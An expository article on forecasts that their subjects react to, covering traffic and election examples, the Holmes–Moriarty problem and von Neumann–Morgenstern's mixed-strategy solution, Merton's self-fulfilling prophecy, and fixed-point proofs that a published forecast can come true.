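# Public predictions of agents who react to them, from the Holmes–Moriarty problem to performative prediction

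## Private and public predictions

In the social sciences, a public prediction is a forecast that the people it concerns learn of before they act. Economic forecasts, election polls and traffic reports are common examples. People who hear a forecast may change their plans because of it, so a forecast that would have been correct if kept private can turn out wrong, and one that would have been wrong can come true. This raises the question of whether a forecaster who knows an agent (a person, firm or machine that makes choices) well can make a forecast that stays correct after the agent learns it. Writers have returned to this question from 1893, when Arthur Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty guess at each other's moves, to the machine-learning research of the 2020s.

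Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the distinction between private and public predictions to *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954). A prediction is public if its subjects learn of it, or can work it out for themselves, before they act. Otherwise it is private. The distinction depends on the subjects' knowledge, so a newspaper forecast that none of them reads is private, while a forecast kept in a locked drawer is public if they can reproduce the reasoning behind it.

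### A forecast for a bridge

Suppose drivers in a city can cross the river by bridge or tunnel, and a traffic service wants to announce each morning the share who will take the bridge. On a morning without an announcement, 70% take it. The service knows this from its records, so 70% is a correct private prediction. If the service publishes a figure, drivers may react to it. The reaction function R gives the share y = R(p) who take the bridge for each published share p.

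If the drivers ignore the service, R(p) is 70% whatever the service publishes, so 70% is correct as both a private and a public prediction.

Now let some of them care about the crowd. Say that 40% of drivers always take the bridge, because the tunnel would carry them far out of their way, and that 10% never do. Each of the remaining 50% has a limit, the largest share on the bridge that he or she will put up with, and these limits range evenly from 0 to 100%. When the service publishes p, the drivers whose limits lie above p take the bridge and the others choose the tunnel. The share on the bridge is therefore 40% + 50% × (1 − p), which comes to 90% minus half of p. (With no announcement, these drivers expect 40% on the bridge, which is why 70% turn up.)

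| Published share | On the bridge if drivers ignore the forecast | On the bridge if drivers partly avoid the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 70% | 45% |

Publishing the correct private prediction of 70% now gives an error of 15 points, because only 55% come. If the service publishes 55% the next day, 62.5% come. The only forecast that comes true after publication is 60%, the solution of p = 90% − p/2. A forecast with p = R(p) is called self-consistent, and p is then a fixed point of R, a value that the function leaves unchanged. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Herbert Simon in the same year, proved that a reaction function without jumps always has at least one fixed point if the outcome stays within set bounds.

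The 70% forecast is self-defeating for these drivers because publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a platform that displays a video prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) links the two effects to two kinds of people. "Hermits", such as drivers choosing between two routes, do the opposite of what they expect others to do. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like bank depositors who withdraw their money when they expect other depositors to withdraw theirs. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. If a rumour that 80% of depositors will withdraw raises withdrawals from 5% to 30%, its figure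 is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

Publishing a forecast that leaves out people's reactions to it can make them worse off. In *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, Klügl and Bazzan (2004) simulated 18 commuters who repeatedly chose between a main road and a side road. In the version with forecasts, each commuter announced a provisional choice, the program computed a forecast from these choices, and the commuters could then reconsider. When none of them reacted to the forecast, an average of about 12.3 used the main road. When all of them reacted and had little tolerance for an unfavourable forecast, that number fell to 9.1 and the average expected reward dropped from 9.58 to 7.40. With more tolerance, 11.5 used the main road and the reward recovered to 8.92. The forecast described what drivers intended before they heard it, as the 70% figure does for the bridge. Klügl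 and Bazzan concluded that traffic does not settle into equilibrium when a large share of drivers reacts. Their conclusion applies to forecasts made this way and does not rule out that a better-chosen forecast would work.

### What the forecaster has to know

To publish 60%, the traffic service needs to know the reaction function as well as the record of past mornings. Palacio-Vera points out that this function includes how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose a random half of the drivers hear and believe it while the other half behave as before. The share on the bridge is then 80% minus a quarter of p, and the self-consistent forecast rises from 60% to 64%. If the service kept publishing 60%, the actual share would be 65%.

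Whether people believe a forecast also depends on the forecaster's record. Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, had nine people choose repeatedly between two routes in a laboratory. Route 1 gave each player 34 points minus 4 for every player on it, and route 2 gave 28 minus 6 for every player on it, so everyone earned 10 when six players chose route 1 and three chose route 2. In one version, the computer advised some players to switch and the others to stay. Players followed about 92% of the advice to stay. Their compliance with advice to switch rose and fell with its reliability, which in turn fell when fewer players complied. The group was tiny and received personal advice instead of a general forecast, but public forecasters face the same difficulty. A service whose forecasts have been wrong for a week faces a different reaction function from the one it started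 with, so a different forecast would now be correct.

According to *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024), drivers' routing decisions depend on forecasts of delay, and these decisions change the traffic patterns that the forecasting models use as data.

### Rational agents and contrarians

People can change their minds on hearing a forecast and still be rational in the usual sense of economics and decision theory. An agent is rational if it picks what serves its aims, given what it believes. The aims need not be sensible or the beliefs true. Palacio-Vera's rational actor compares the benefits and costs of an action, and he adds that this need not involve deliberation. The crowd-avoiding drivers were rational on the morning when they wrongly expected 40% on the bridge. The forecast gives them a new belief, and with the same aims as before, some of them now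 do better in the tunnel.

These drivers care about the forecast only as evidence about traffic. They do not mind being predictable, and once the service announces an accurate 60%, none of them has a reason to act against it. A contrarian, by contrast, is an agent who wants to act differently than predicted. When the service gives a single contrarian driver a yes-or-no forecast of whether she will take the bridge, she takes the tunnel if the forecast is yes and the bridge if it is no. The reaction function turns each forecast into its opposite, so it has no fixed point, and every forecast she hears is wrong.

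Anyone who knows her habit and what the service has told her can still predict with certainty which way she will go. The service itself can announce "bridge" and privately predict "tunnel", and its private prediction will be correct every day. Palacio-Vera describes the same difference between public and private predictions for a crowd. A forecaster knows that the share of a group who cooperate will be half of whatever share is announced. The forecaster announces 7/8 and privately predicts 7/16, so the announcement is wrong but the private prediction is correct. Knowing an agent well is therefore enough for a correct private prediction, but no yes-or-no public prediction about a contrarian can be correct, however well the forecaster knows her. Philosophers have disputed since the 1960s whether this makes such an agent unpredictable in any deeper sense. By the definition above, she can be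 rational, provided that defying the forecast is what she wants most.

### What a forecast can be about

The result for the contrarian depends on the forecast being about one act with two possible outcomes. A driver can respond to such a forecast in only four ways. If she takes the bridge regardless or the tunnel regardless, exactly one of the two possible forecasts is right. Either forecast would come true if she does whatever the service predicts, and neither would if she does the opposite.

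An average over many people responds more smoothly to a forecast, even if each person's choice is abrupt. Each crowd-avoiding driver in the bridge example switches from bridge to tunnel when the published share reaches that driver's limit, so the total moves smoothly only because the limits differ. If all of these drivers had the same limit of 55%, a forecast of 54% would bring 90% of the city's drivers onto the bridge and a forecast of 55% would leave 40% there. No published figure would then come true. The service can also forecast 60% correctly without knowing which drivers will take the bridge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish economic forecasting, where one central figure about the whole economy affects behaviour, from machine learning, where a model issues a separate prediction for each individual and people react to their own.

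Predictions about individuals often take the form of a probability. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from age and smoking history. The estimate influences the patient's treatment and habits, which change the risk. A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 70% was right, so the usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, on the mornings when the service gives a driver a 70% chance of taking the bridge, she should take it about 70% of the time.

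The earlier arithmetic still applies to a driver who wavers. If her chance of taking the bridge is 90% minus half of the announced chance, an announcement of 60% is correct. The contrarian instead takes the bridge whenever the announced chance is below 50% and the tunnel otherwise. Her actual chance of taking the bridge is always 100% or zero, and no announced number matches it. If the service announces 49% and 51% on alternate days, its forecasts average 50% and she takes the bridge on half of the days, so they are right on average. But each forecast is off by 51 percentage points, because she always takes the bridge on the 49% days and the tunnel on the 51% days.

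Perdomo's definitions of a correct forecast range from matching the overall averages to matching the exact probability for every kind of case. He proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always come close to passing a suitable set of statistical tests whose strictness lies between those extremes, even if the reaction jumps as the contrarian's does. Whether anyone can publicly forecast the contrarian's behavior therefore depends partly on what counts as a correct forecast.

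### Forecasts that agents work out for themselves

The traffic service can avoid this problem by keeping its prediction private, but only while the drivers cannot do the calculation themselves. Suppose that they all know how the limits are distributed, and that each knows that the others know. A driver who starts by expecting 40% on the bridge can see that if everyone expects this, 70% will come. But if everyone expects 70%, 55% will come, and if everyone expects 55%, 62.5% will. Only an expectation of 60% comes true when everyone holds it. If the drivers all come to expect 60%, the service's unpublished prediction of 70% is wrong although nobody has heard it, and an unpublished prediction of 60% counts as public because the drivers already expect it.

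Game theorists would call the outcome at 60% a Nash equilibrium. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines this as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own. With 60% on the bridge, the drivers there with limits above 60% are content to stay, and so are those with lower limits in the tunnel. Giocoli stresses that reaching such a point by thought alone is demanding, because each player has to anticipate the others' moves correctly. He also recovers a less demanding account from a section of John Nash's doctoral thesis that Nash left out of the published version. On this "mass-action" interpretation, people play the same game over many rounds and learn from experience which options work best. They don't need full knowledge of the game or special powers of reasoning.

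The laboratory route-choice experiments of Helbing and colleagues give some support to the account from experience. Players did not know the payoff rules at first and could not talk to each other. In a version without advice, the computer showed each player the payoff they had just earned and what they would have earned on the other route. In this version, players took route 1 about two-thirds of the time, which matches the equilibrium of six out of nine. Individual choices were much less stable, with calm periods giving way to bursts of switching, usually after one player changed route in the hope of earning more than the rest. The calm periods grew longer only slowly over hundreds of rounds. An observer could have forecast the average well from the payoffs alone but would have had trouble forecasting any one player's next choice.

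## 1893–1944: The Holmes–Moriarty problem

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem" (1893), Sherlock Holmes flees London with Dr Watson because Professor Moriarty, the head of a criminal organisation, means to kill him. They take a train to Dover, planning to cross from there to the Continent. As it leaves, Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform. He expects Moriarty to hire a special train and overtake them, so he and Watson get off early, at Canterbury, and watch the special train rush past. Holmes remarks that it would have been a masterstroke if Moriarty had deduced what Holmes would deduce and acted on it.

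Holmes's private prediction was correct, but Moriarty was clever enough to have worked it out himself. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern used the story in 1928 and 1935 to ask what happens when each man can reproduce the other's reasoning. In 1944 he and the mathematician John von Neumann published an answer.

### Morgenstern's endless chain

Morgenstern first told the story in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), his 1928 book on whether anyone can forecast the economy. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern wrote it during a stay at Harvard. The Harvard Economic Service, a forecasting business there, based its forecasts on three curves, A, B and C, for speculation, business activity and the money market. Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for such regular patterns. According to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and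 Statistics* (2020), he also held that economic data were too mixed and the samples too small for statistical induction.

The Holmes–Moriarty argument concerns two people who know everything relevant about each other, so it does not depend on bad data. Suppose Holmes starts out for Dover and the two men then take turns thinking one step further.

| Step | Who is thinking | What he expects | His best choice |
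|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holmes | no pursuit | Dover |
| 1 | Moriarty | Holmes goes to Dover | Dover |
| 2 | Holmes | Moriarty goes to Dover | Canterbury |
| 3 | Moriarty | Holmes stops at Canterbury | Canterbury |
| 4 | Holmes | Moriarty stops at Canterbury | Dover |
| 5 | Moriarty | Holmes goes to Dover | Dover |

The cycle restarts at step 5. Conan Doyle's characters stop at steps 1 and 2. Each time either man thinks one round further, his best choice switches to the other station.

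The number of steps that a person carries out is his depth of reasoning. Greater depth does not by itself help. If Holmes stops at step 2 and gets off at Canterbury, a Moriarty who stops at step 3 catches him. A Moriarty who goes on to step 5 travels to Dover and misses him, exactly as he would have done at step 1. To win, a player has to know where the other will stop and go one step beyond. Two equally clever men who know that they are equally clever have nowhere to stop. (How many steps real people take is a question for experiments, which came much later.)

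Morgenstern called this an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". He thought that more knowledge could not end it, and that one of the men would have to make an arbitrary decision, which the other would have to foresee too. In a passage from the 1928 book, quoted in Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010), Morgenstern imagined two other endings. The men might think so much that they never act, or the less intelligent one might give himself up at Victoria Station because running away would be pointless.

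### Two conclusions about economics

Morgenstern drew one conclusion about forecasters and another about economic theory. The first, as Friedman reports it, was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". A forecaster who announces a boom or a slump is like Holmes telling Moriarty his plans. In a 1929 review, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan (1995), Arthur Marget admired the courage of this challenge to the institutes then spending heavily on business forecasting. He added that the book would deserve attention even if its specific arguments proved unsound. Morgenstern went on to direct the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research from 1931 to 1938.

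Morgenstern's second conclusion, in his 1935 article "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium", was that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium cannot coexist. An economy is in equilibrium when everyone's plans fit together, so that nobody has a reason to revise them. Many economists assumed that people in such an economy foresee the future perfectly. Morgenstern replied that these people would have to be "demi-gods", and that even demigods would be stuck, because each would have to foresee the others' responses to his own foresight, as Holmes and Moriarty do. He thought that having more than two people made the problem worse.

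The story does not fully support either conclusion. The chain of reasoning never settles because Moriarty wants to be where Holmes is and Holmes wants to be elsewhere. Mutual foresight causes no such problem when two people want the same thing. Suppose Holmes and Watson had lost each other at Victoria and each wanted to find the other. If Watson expects Holmes at Canterbury, he gets off there. If Holmes foresees this, he gets off there too, and neither has a reason to change his mind, however many steps of reasoning they add.

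A forecast is not always harder to get right when more people react to it, either. The bridge forecast of 60% comes true for a whole city of drivers, many of them trying to avoid each other, because their total changes smoothly with the forecast, whereas Holmes switches abruptly between two stations. Morgenstern's claim about "any widely accepted forecast" is therefore too strong.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, found a different fault in Morgenstern's argument about equilibrium. Glasner (2017), in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, thinks that Morgenstern's attack probably prompted Hayek's 1937 paper "Economics and Knowledge". People plan future purchases and sales based on the prices they expect. Their plans can all succeed only if they expect the same prices and their expectations are correct. For Hayek, correct foresight in this sense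 is part of what economists mean by equilibrium over time, so economists need not claim that people are remarkably good at prediction or that this ability brings the equilibrium about. In Glasner's view, Morgenstern had mistaken a definition for a causal claim.

If equilibrium and correct foresight are two descriptions of one state, as Hayek argued, then people in a situation with no equilibrium cannot all foresee correctly. Glasner says this is true of Holmes and Moriarty if they meet only once and cannot choose at random. They cannot both foresee each other's choice correctly, because there is no pair of choices that both would stick to. This conclusion is specific to their contest and does not settle whether a market has an equilibrium.

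### The game of 1944

Morgenstern's 1935 article led the mathematician Eduard Čech to point him to a 1928 paper by von Neumann. The Nazis dismissed Morgenstern from his posts in 1938, and he moved to Princeton, where he and von Neumann began to work together. In the opening chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they claim that typical problems of economic behaviour are "strictly identical" with suitable games of strategy. Later in the book, they use Holmes's escape from London as an example.

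Von Neumann's 1928 paper proved the minimax theorem for games between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player can guarantee himself a certain average result, and neither can guarantee himself a better one. To do so, a player may need a mixed strategy, in which he chooses at random with fixed probabilities, rather than a pure strategy, which is a definite choice. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, recounts that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued in 1953 that Émile Borel had founded game theory in notes of the 1920s. Von Neumann answered that Borel had not managed to prove the minimax theorem.

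Carter reproduces the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave to Moriarty. Holmes's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 if both men get off at the same station, because he then kills Holmes. He scores −50 if Holmes reaches Dover safely, since Holmes can then leave the country. He scores 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, as in Conan Doyle's story, because Holmes is still in England. No box in the table is stable. If both men are bound for Dover, Holmes would rather stop at Canterbury. Moriarty would then rather stop there too, so Holmes would go on to Dover, and Moriarty would follow him.

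Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q. His average payoff is 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − q) = 100 − 100q if Holmes stops at Canterbury. Moriarty does not know which Holmes will do, so he looks for the q that makes the smaller of these payoffs as large as possible. One rises with q and the other falls, so the best q makes them equal. Setting 150q − 50 = 100 − 100q gives q = 0.6. Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60% and stop at Canterbury with probability 40%, which gives him an average payoff of 40 whatever Holmes does.

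Holmes solves the same problem from his side. If he goes to Dover with probability p, Moriarty averages 100p by going to Dover and −50p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 150p, by stopping at Canterbury. The two averages are equal at p = 0.4, so Holmes should go to Dover 40% of the time and get off at Canterbury 60% of the time. This holds Moriarty to an average of 40.

If the two men make their random choices independently, there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that both go to Dover and a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance that both go to Canterbury. Holmes therefore has a 48% chance of dying. He has a 36% chance of escaping at Canterbury while Moriarty goes to Dover, and a 16% chance of reaching the Continent. Moriarty's average payoff is 48 from the killings minus 8 from the escapes abroad, which is the 40 that both calculations gave.

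Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this with a case in which both men toss fair coins. Holmes's chance of survival then falls from 52% to 50%, but his average payoff improves slightly, from −40 to −37.5, because he gets to the Continent more often. The fair coin is still a bad idea for Holmes because Moriarty, if he knew about it, could raise his own average to 50 by always going to Dover. Against the 40/60 mixture, Moriarty can't average more than 40 whatever he does.

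It does not, however, fix Holmes's risk of death at 48%, which depends on both men keeping to their mixtures. If Holmes follows his mixture, he dies 40% of the time when Moriarty always goes to Dover and 60% of the time when Moriarty always stops at Canterbury. In the second case, Holmes escapes to the Continent if he survives, which makes up for the higher risk of death on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, so his mixture guarantees him the same average payoff either way.

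### Announcing the odds

The solution allows someone who knows Holmes to make a public prediction by announcing to both men the chance that Holmes will go to Dover.

| Announced chance of Dover | Moriarty's average at Dover | Moriarty's average at Canterbury | Moriarty's best choice | Holmes's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Canterbury | Dover |
| 20% | 20 | 70 | Canterbury | Dover |
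| 40% | 40 | 40 | either | either, if Moriarty mixes 60/40 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Dover | Canterbury |
| 100% | 100 | −50 | Dover | Canterbury |

Announcing any figure except 40% gives Moriarty a definite best choice. Holmes can work out that choice and will go to the other station, which makes the announcement wrong. Announcing 40% gives Moriarty no reason to prefer either station, and if Moriarty goes to Dover with a 60% chance, Holmes has no reason to prefer one either. The morning newspaper could print both probabilities without helping either man. No such number exists for the contrarian driver, because she never leaves her choice to chance.

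Morgenstern wrote in 1935 that only an arbitrary act could break the chain, and that the other man would have to foresee this act too. If the act is a random choice, the other man can foresee its odds but not its result. Morgenstern also said that economists who wanted to limit foresight would have to state the limits exactly, and he doubted that any sense of full rationality would survive. The 1944 solution sets an exact limit. Each man knows everything about the other except the result of his random choice, and both can still be fully rational. The two men still cannot both have literally unlimited foresight, because if Moriarty could foresee the result of Holmes's random choice, he would meet Holmes on the platform every time.

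The two men cannot agree on a definite prediction of where Holmes will get off. If both expect him to stop at Canterbury, Moriarty has a reason to go there, and Holmes then has a reason to go on to Dover. They can agree only on the probability that he will get off at each station.

### Conan Doyle's ending

In a footnote that Carter quotes in full, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their solution with the story. They excused Conan Doyle for leaving out mixed strategies and thought his solution was the best possible without them, since each character makes the choice that their solution gives the higher probability. Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes stops at Canterbury, each with a 60% chance, so the story's ending has a 36% chance and is the likeliest of the four outcomes. But they found Holmes's complete victory somewhat misleading because the odds favour Moriarty. By their calculation,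 Holmes "is as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves Victoria.

Holmes is still more likely to live than to die. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that the odds favour Moriarty, meaning that his average payoff of 40 is above zero, but they chose where to put zero. Subtracting 40 from every number in the table would make the game look even without changing either man's best mixture.

Carter objects that Holmes is never 48% dead. Before the two men choose, Holmes has a 48% chance of dying, and once they have chosen he is either dead or alive. The remark may well have been a joke. Carter has a stronger case against another part of the footnote, where von Neumann and Morgenstern return to the 1928 suggestion that the journey is unnecessary because the loser could be known before it starts. In 1928 Morgenstern could imagine the less intelligent man surrendering at Victoria. Under the 1944 solution,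 neither man has a reason to surrender. Holmes has a 52% chance of surviving the trip and none if he hands himself over, so Carter says he should insist on playing the game out.

### Why keep to the odds?

The indifference that makes the odds safe to announce also leaves Holmes and Moriarty without a reason to follow them. If Moriarty believes that Holmes will follow the 40/60 mixture, he averages 40 by going to Dover, by stopping at Canterbury or by any mixture of the two, so he has no reason to avoid 60/40 or to choose it. In the bridge example, by contrast, the drivers make the forecast of 60% come true by pursuing their own interests.

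Von Neumann's reason for mixing was that it protects a player whose opponent discovers his strategy. A Moriarty who always goes to Dover does as well as one who mixes, provided that Holmes does not find out. If Holmes does find out, he gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty scores 0. The 60/40 mixture guarantees Moriarty an average of 40 even if Holmes knows the odds. This is a good reason to mix for someone who expects his opponent to see through him, as in the situation Morgenstern described, but a weaker one for someone who thinks his opponent is careless. If Moriarty learns that Holmes is tossing a fair coin, for example, he gives up 10 points on average by keeping to 60/40 instead of going to Dover.

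The same difficulty returns after Holmes has randomized. Suppose the result is Canterbury. If he still believes that Moriarty is mixing 60/40, he expects to do just as well by going to Dover instead. But if he ignores results he dislikes, he no longer goes to Dover 40% of the time, and a Moriarty who knows his tastes can take advantage.

On another reading, the probabilities describe what each man believes about the other, so there is no need to explain why anyone would toss a coin. Holmes may have already decided to stop at Canterbury, and the 40% is the chance of Dover that Moriarty assigns because he does not know Holmes's reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* draws a related contrast between games and decisions under ordinary uncertainty. A farmer can treat rain as a move of nature, but a player has to estimate the chances of an opponent's moves by working out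 how the opponent will reason.

Edgar Allan Poe had described a player of this kind in 1844, in "The Purloined Letter". His detective, Dupin, tells of a schoolboy who wins marbles by guessing whether the number in another boy's hand is odd or even. The schoolboy first judges how cunning the other boy is. A simple boy who held an even number last time will switch to odd, while a slightly cleverer one will think of switching, decide this is too obvious and stay with even. Kadane (2009), in *Bayesian Thought in Early Modern Detective Stories*, finds Dupin's ideas very similar to Bayesian game theory, in which players assign probabilities to what they do not know about each other. The schoolboy succeeds because he can tell how many steps ahead his opponents think. Against a boy he could not judge in this way, he would have to guess at something like even odds.

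On the belief reading, neither man has to keep to the odds, but this does not explain why they should hold exactly these beliefs. One answer is that they could not keep any others if each knew what the other believed. If Moriarty thought Holmes was more than 40% likely to go to Dover, he would go there himself. Holmes, knowing this, would stop at Canterbury, and Moriarty would have no grounds for his belief. This argument still leaves out how two strangers would arrive at the right beliefs.

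They would also need to know each other's payoffs. Brown University's *Handout 4 for Zero Sum Games* tells the story with different payoffs. Holmes cares only about reaching the Continent, and from Canterbury he can try a boat that gets him there half of the time. By the same method, Holmes should now go to Dover one time in three instead of two in five, and Moriarty should go there two times in three, which gives Holmes a one-in-three chance of escaping. A forecaster who announced the 1944 odds to these two men would be wrong, because Moriarty would respond to a 40% chance of Dover by going there for certain.

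The two readings also differ on what a third person could predict. If Holmes really tosses a weighted coin, nobody, including Holmes, can make a better prediction before it lands than a 40% chance of Dover. If the 40% is only Moriarty's belief, Watson may know Holmes well enough to predict Canterbury with confidence, and he will be right as long as neither Holmes nor Moriarty learns of the prediction.

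## 1948–1954: Proofs that a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that a widely accepted forecast defeats itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) described the opposite case, a forecast that comes true only because people believe it. His example is the fictional Last National Bank, which is sound when a rumour spreads one Wednesday in 1932 that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to take out their money, the queue alarms others, and by the end of Thursday the rumour has ruined a bank that would otherwise have survived for many years.

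Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. (The term now also covers forecasts that had a fair chance of coming true anyway.) His main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they thought Black workers were natural strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers, jobless after the First World War, then took strikebreaking jobs because no other work was open to them. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions admitted Black workers. The comparison is loose, since those industries may have differed in other ways, but it fits his account better than the unionists'.

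In a footnote, Merton mentioned but did not pursue the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails. The philosopher Karl Popper covered both with the term "Oedipus effect", which he used for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event. The name comes from the legend in which an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the attempts to escape this fate bring it about. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, treats Popper's term as a later name for Merton's idea, though Popper's term is broader.

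### The doubt about social science

Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Many philosophers of the time believed in the unity of science, the principle that the social and natural sciences share one method, testing theories by checking their predictions. The Oedipus effect made this principle harder to maintain, and *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that Popper never removed the inconsistencies it caused in his own work.

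The philosopher Matthew Kopec argues that a prediction that changes its own outcome causes serious trouble for anyone who counts observations as evidence for or against the theory behind the prediction. Suppose an analyst with a worthless theory of banking announces that the Last National will fail. Depositors panic, the bank fails, and the analyst claims that events have proved him right. Merton called the result a "reign of error". A good theory can also look wrong because its forecast was published, as the traffic service's did when it published 70%.

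The other difficulty is whether a published forecast can be accurate once people react to it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied votes, proved that it can. The difficulty about evidence remains, because an accurate forecast that people have reacted to may still be a poor test of the theory behind it.

### A price forecast and the proof

Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity whose suppliers base their output on the price they expect. A published price forecast changes their expectations, and therefore the supply and the actual price. In Palacio-Vera's summary, the model's equations reduce to a single relation, p = R(P), between the published price P and the actual price p.

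In a hypothetical wheat market, the price per tonne is 150 minus half the price growers expect on average, because growers who expect a higher price plant more. Last year's price was 120. If nobody publishes a forecast, growers expect 120 again and the price comes out at 90, so 90 is the correct private prediction. If a forecaster publishes 90 and the growers believe it, they plant less and the price is 105. If the forecaster publishes 105 instead, the price is 97.5. But a published forecast of 100 comes true, since 150 − 50 = 100.

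To prove that such a figure exists, suppose that the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value, and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. R then turns each published p between 0 and 1 into an outcome between 0 and 1. Suppose also that R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

If the forecaster publishes 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) is zero or more. If the forecaster publishes 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so g(1) is zero or less. Since R has no jumps, neither does g, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, R(p) = p, and the forecast comes true.

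Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the square or is lifted from the paper.

If either condition fails, there may be no correct forecast. The contrarian driver's reaction jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other, so she never makes a forecast come true. If sellers always charge one dollar more than the published price, their reaction, R(p) = p + 1, is continuous but unbounded, and no published price is ever right.

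### Two elections

Simon applied the argument to opinion polls. Voters who hear that one candidate is ahead may switch to the other out of sympathy or to prevent a landslide (the underdog effect), or they may join the likely winner (the bandwagon effect).

In the first of two imaginary elections, a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast p puts her above 50%, so her actual share is R(p) = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.5). If the published forecast is 60%, she gets only 55%. A forecast comes true when p = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.5), which gives 1.5p = 0.85 and p ≈ 0.567, or about 56.7%.

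In the second election, a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a forecast, and he gains 0.4 of a point for every point above 50% that a forecast gives him. If the forecast is p, his vote share is R(p) = 0.52 + 0.4(p − 0.5). A published forecast of 52% therefore gives him 52.8%. Setting p = R(p) gives 0.6p = 0.32, so p ≈ 0.533, and a published forecast of about 53.3% comes true.

| Published share | Result with the underdog effect | Result with the bandwagon effect |
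|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 52% | 59% | 52.8% |
| 53.3% | 58.3% | 53.3% |
| 56.7% | 56.7% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |

In both elections, if the private forecast puts a candidate L points above 50%, and each published point above 50% changes the vote by s points, the forecast that comes true is L/(1 − s) points above 50%. With the underdog effect (s = −0.5), a private forecast 10 points above 50% gives 10/1.5, or 6.7 points. With the bandwagon effect (s = 0.4), a private forecast 2 points above 50% gives 2/0.6, or 3.3 points. Publishing the private forecast unadjusted would produce an error of five points in the first election and less than one point in the second.

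An accurate forecast still affects the vote. Publishing 56.7% lowers the first candidate's vote share by 3.3 points compared with publishing nothing. A forecaster willing to be wrong could make the candidate lose by publishing any figure above 70%. These numbers are invented, but researchers have since run experiments to measure how strongly real polls affect voters.

### Forecasts with several numbers

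The square-and-diagonal argument covers a forecast of one number. A forecast for three candidates contains three shares, and voters may react to all three together. The general proof uses a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. If a continuous function sends every point of a closed, bounded region without holes or dents, such as a disc, a cube or a triangle, to a point in the same region, it sends at least one point to itself.

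The possible results of a three-way election form a triangle, with each corner representing 100% of the vote for one candidate. Suppose candidate A gets 50% minus a quarter of B's published share, because A's opponents rally to B when B looks strong. C gets 14% plus 0.3 of C's own published share, because some of C's supporters desert when C's chances look hopeless, and B gets the rest. If the published forecast is 44% for A, 32% for B and 24% for C, the result is 42%, 36.8% and 21.2%, so all three figures are wrong. A published forecast of 40%, 40% and 20% comes true.

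Correcting the figures separately does not always work, because changing B's figure alters A's result as well as B's. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some combination of figures is right for all three at once. The same holds for a forecast of many prices, provided each price has a floor and a ceiling and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

### Finding the figure

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of making correct private predictions. If a forecaster understands the market or the electorate well enough to predict it privately, publishing the forecast adds no obstacle in principle. But the forecaster also has to know the reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, as the traffic service did.

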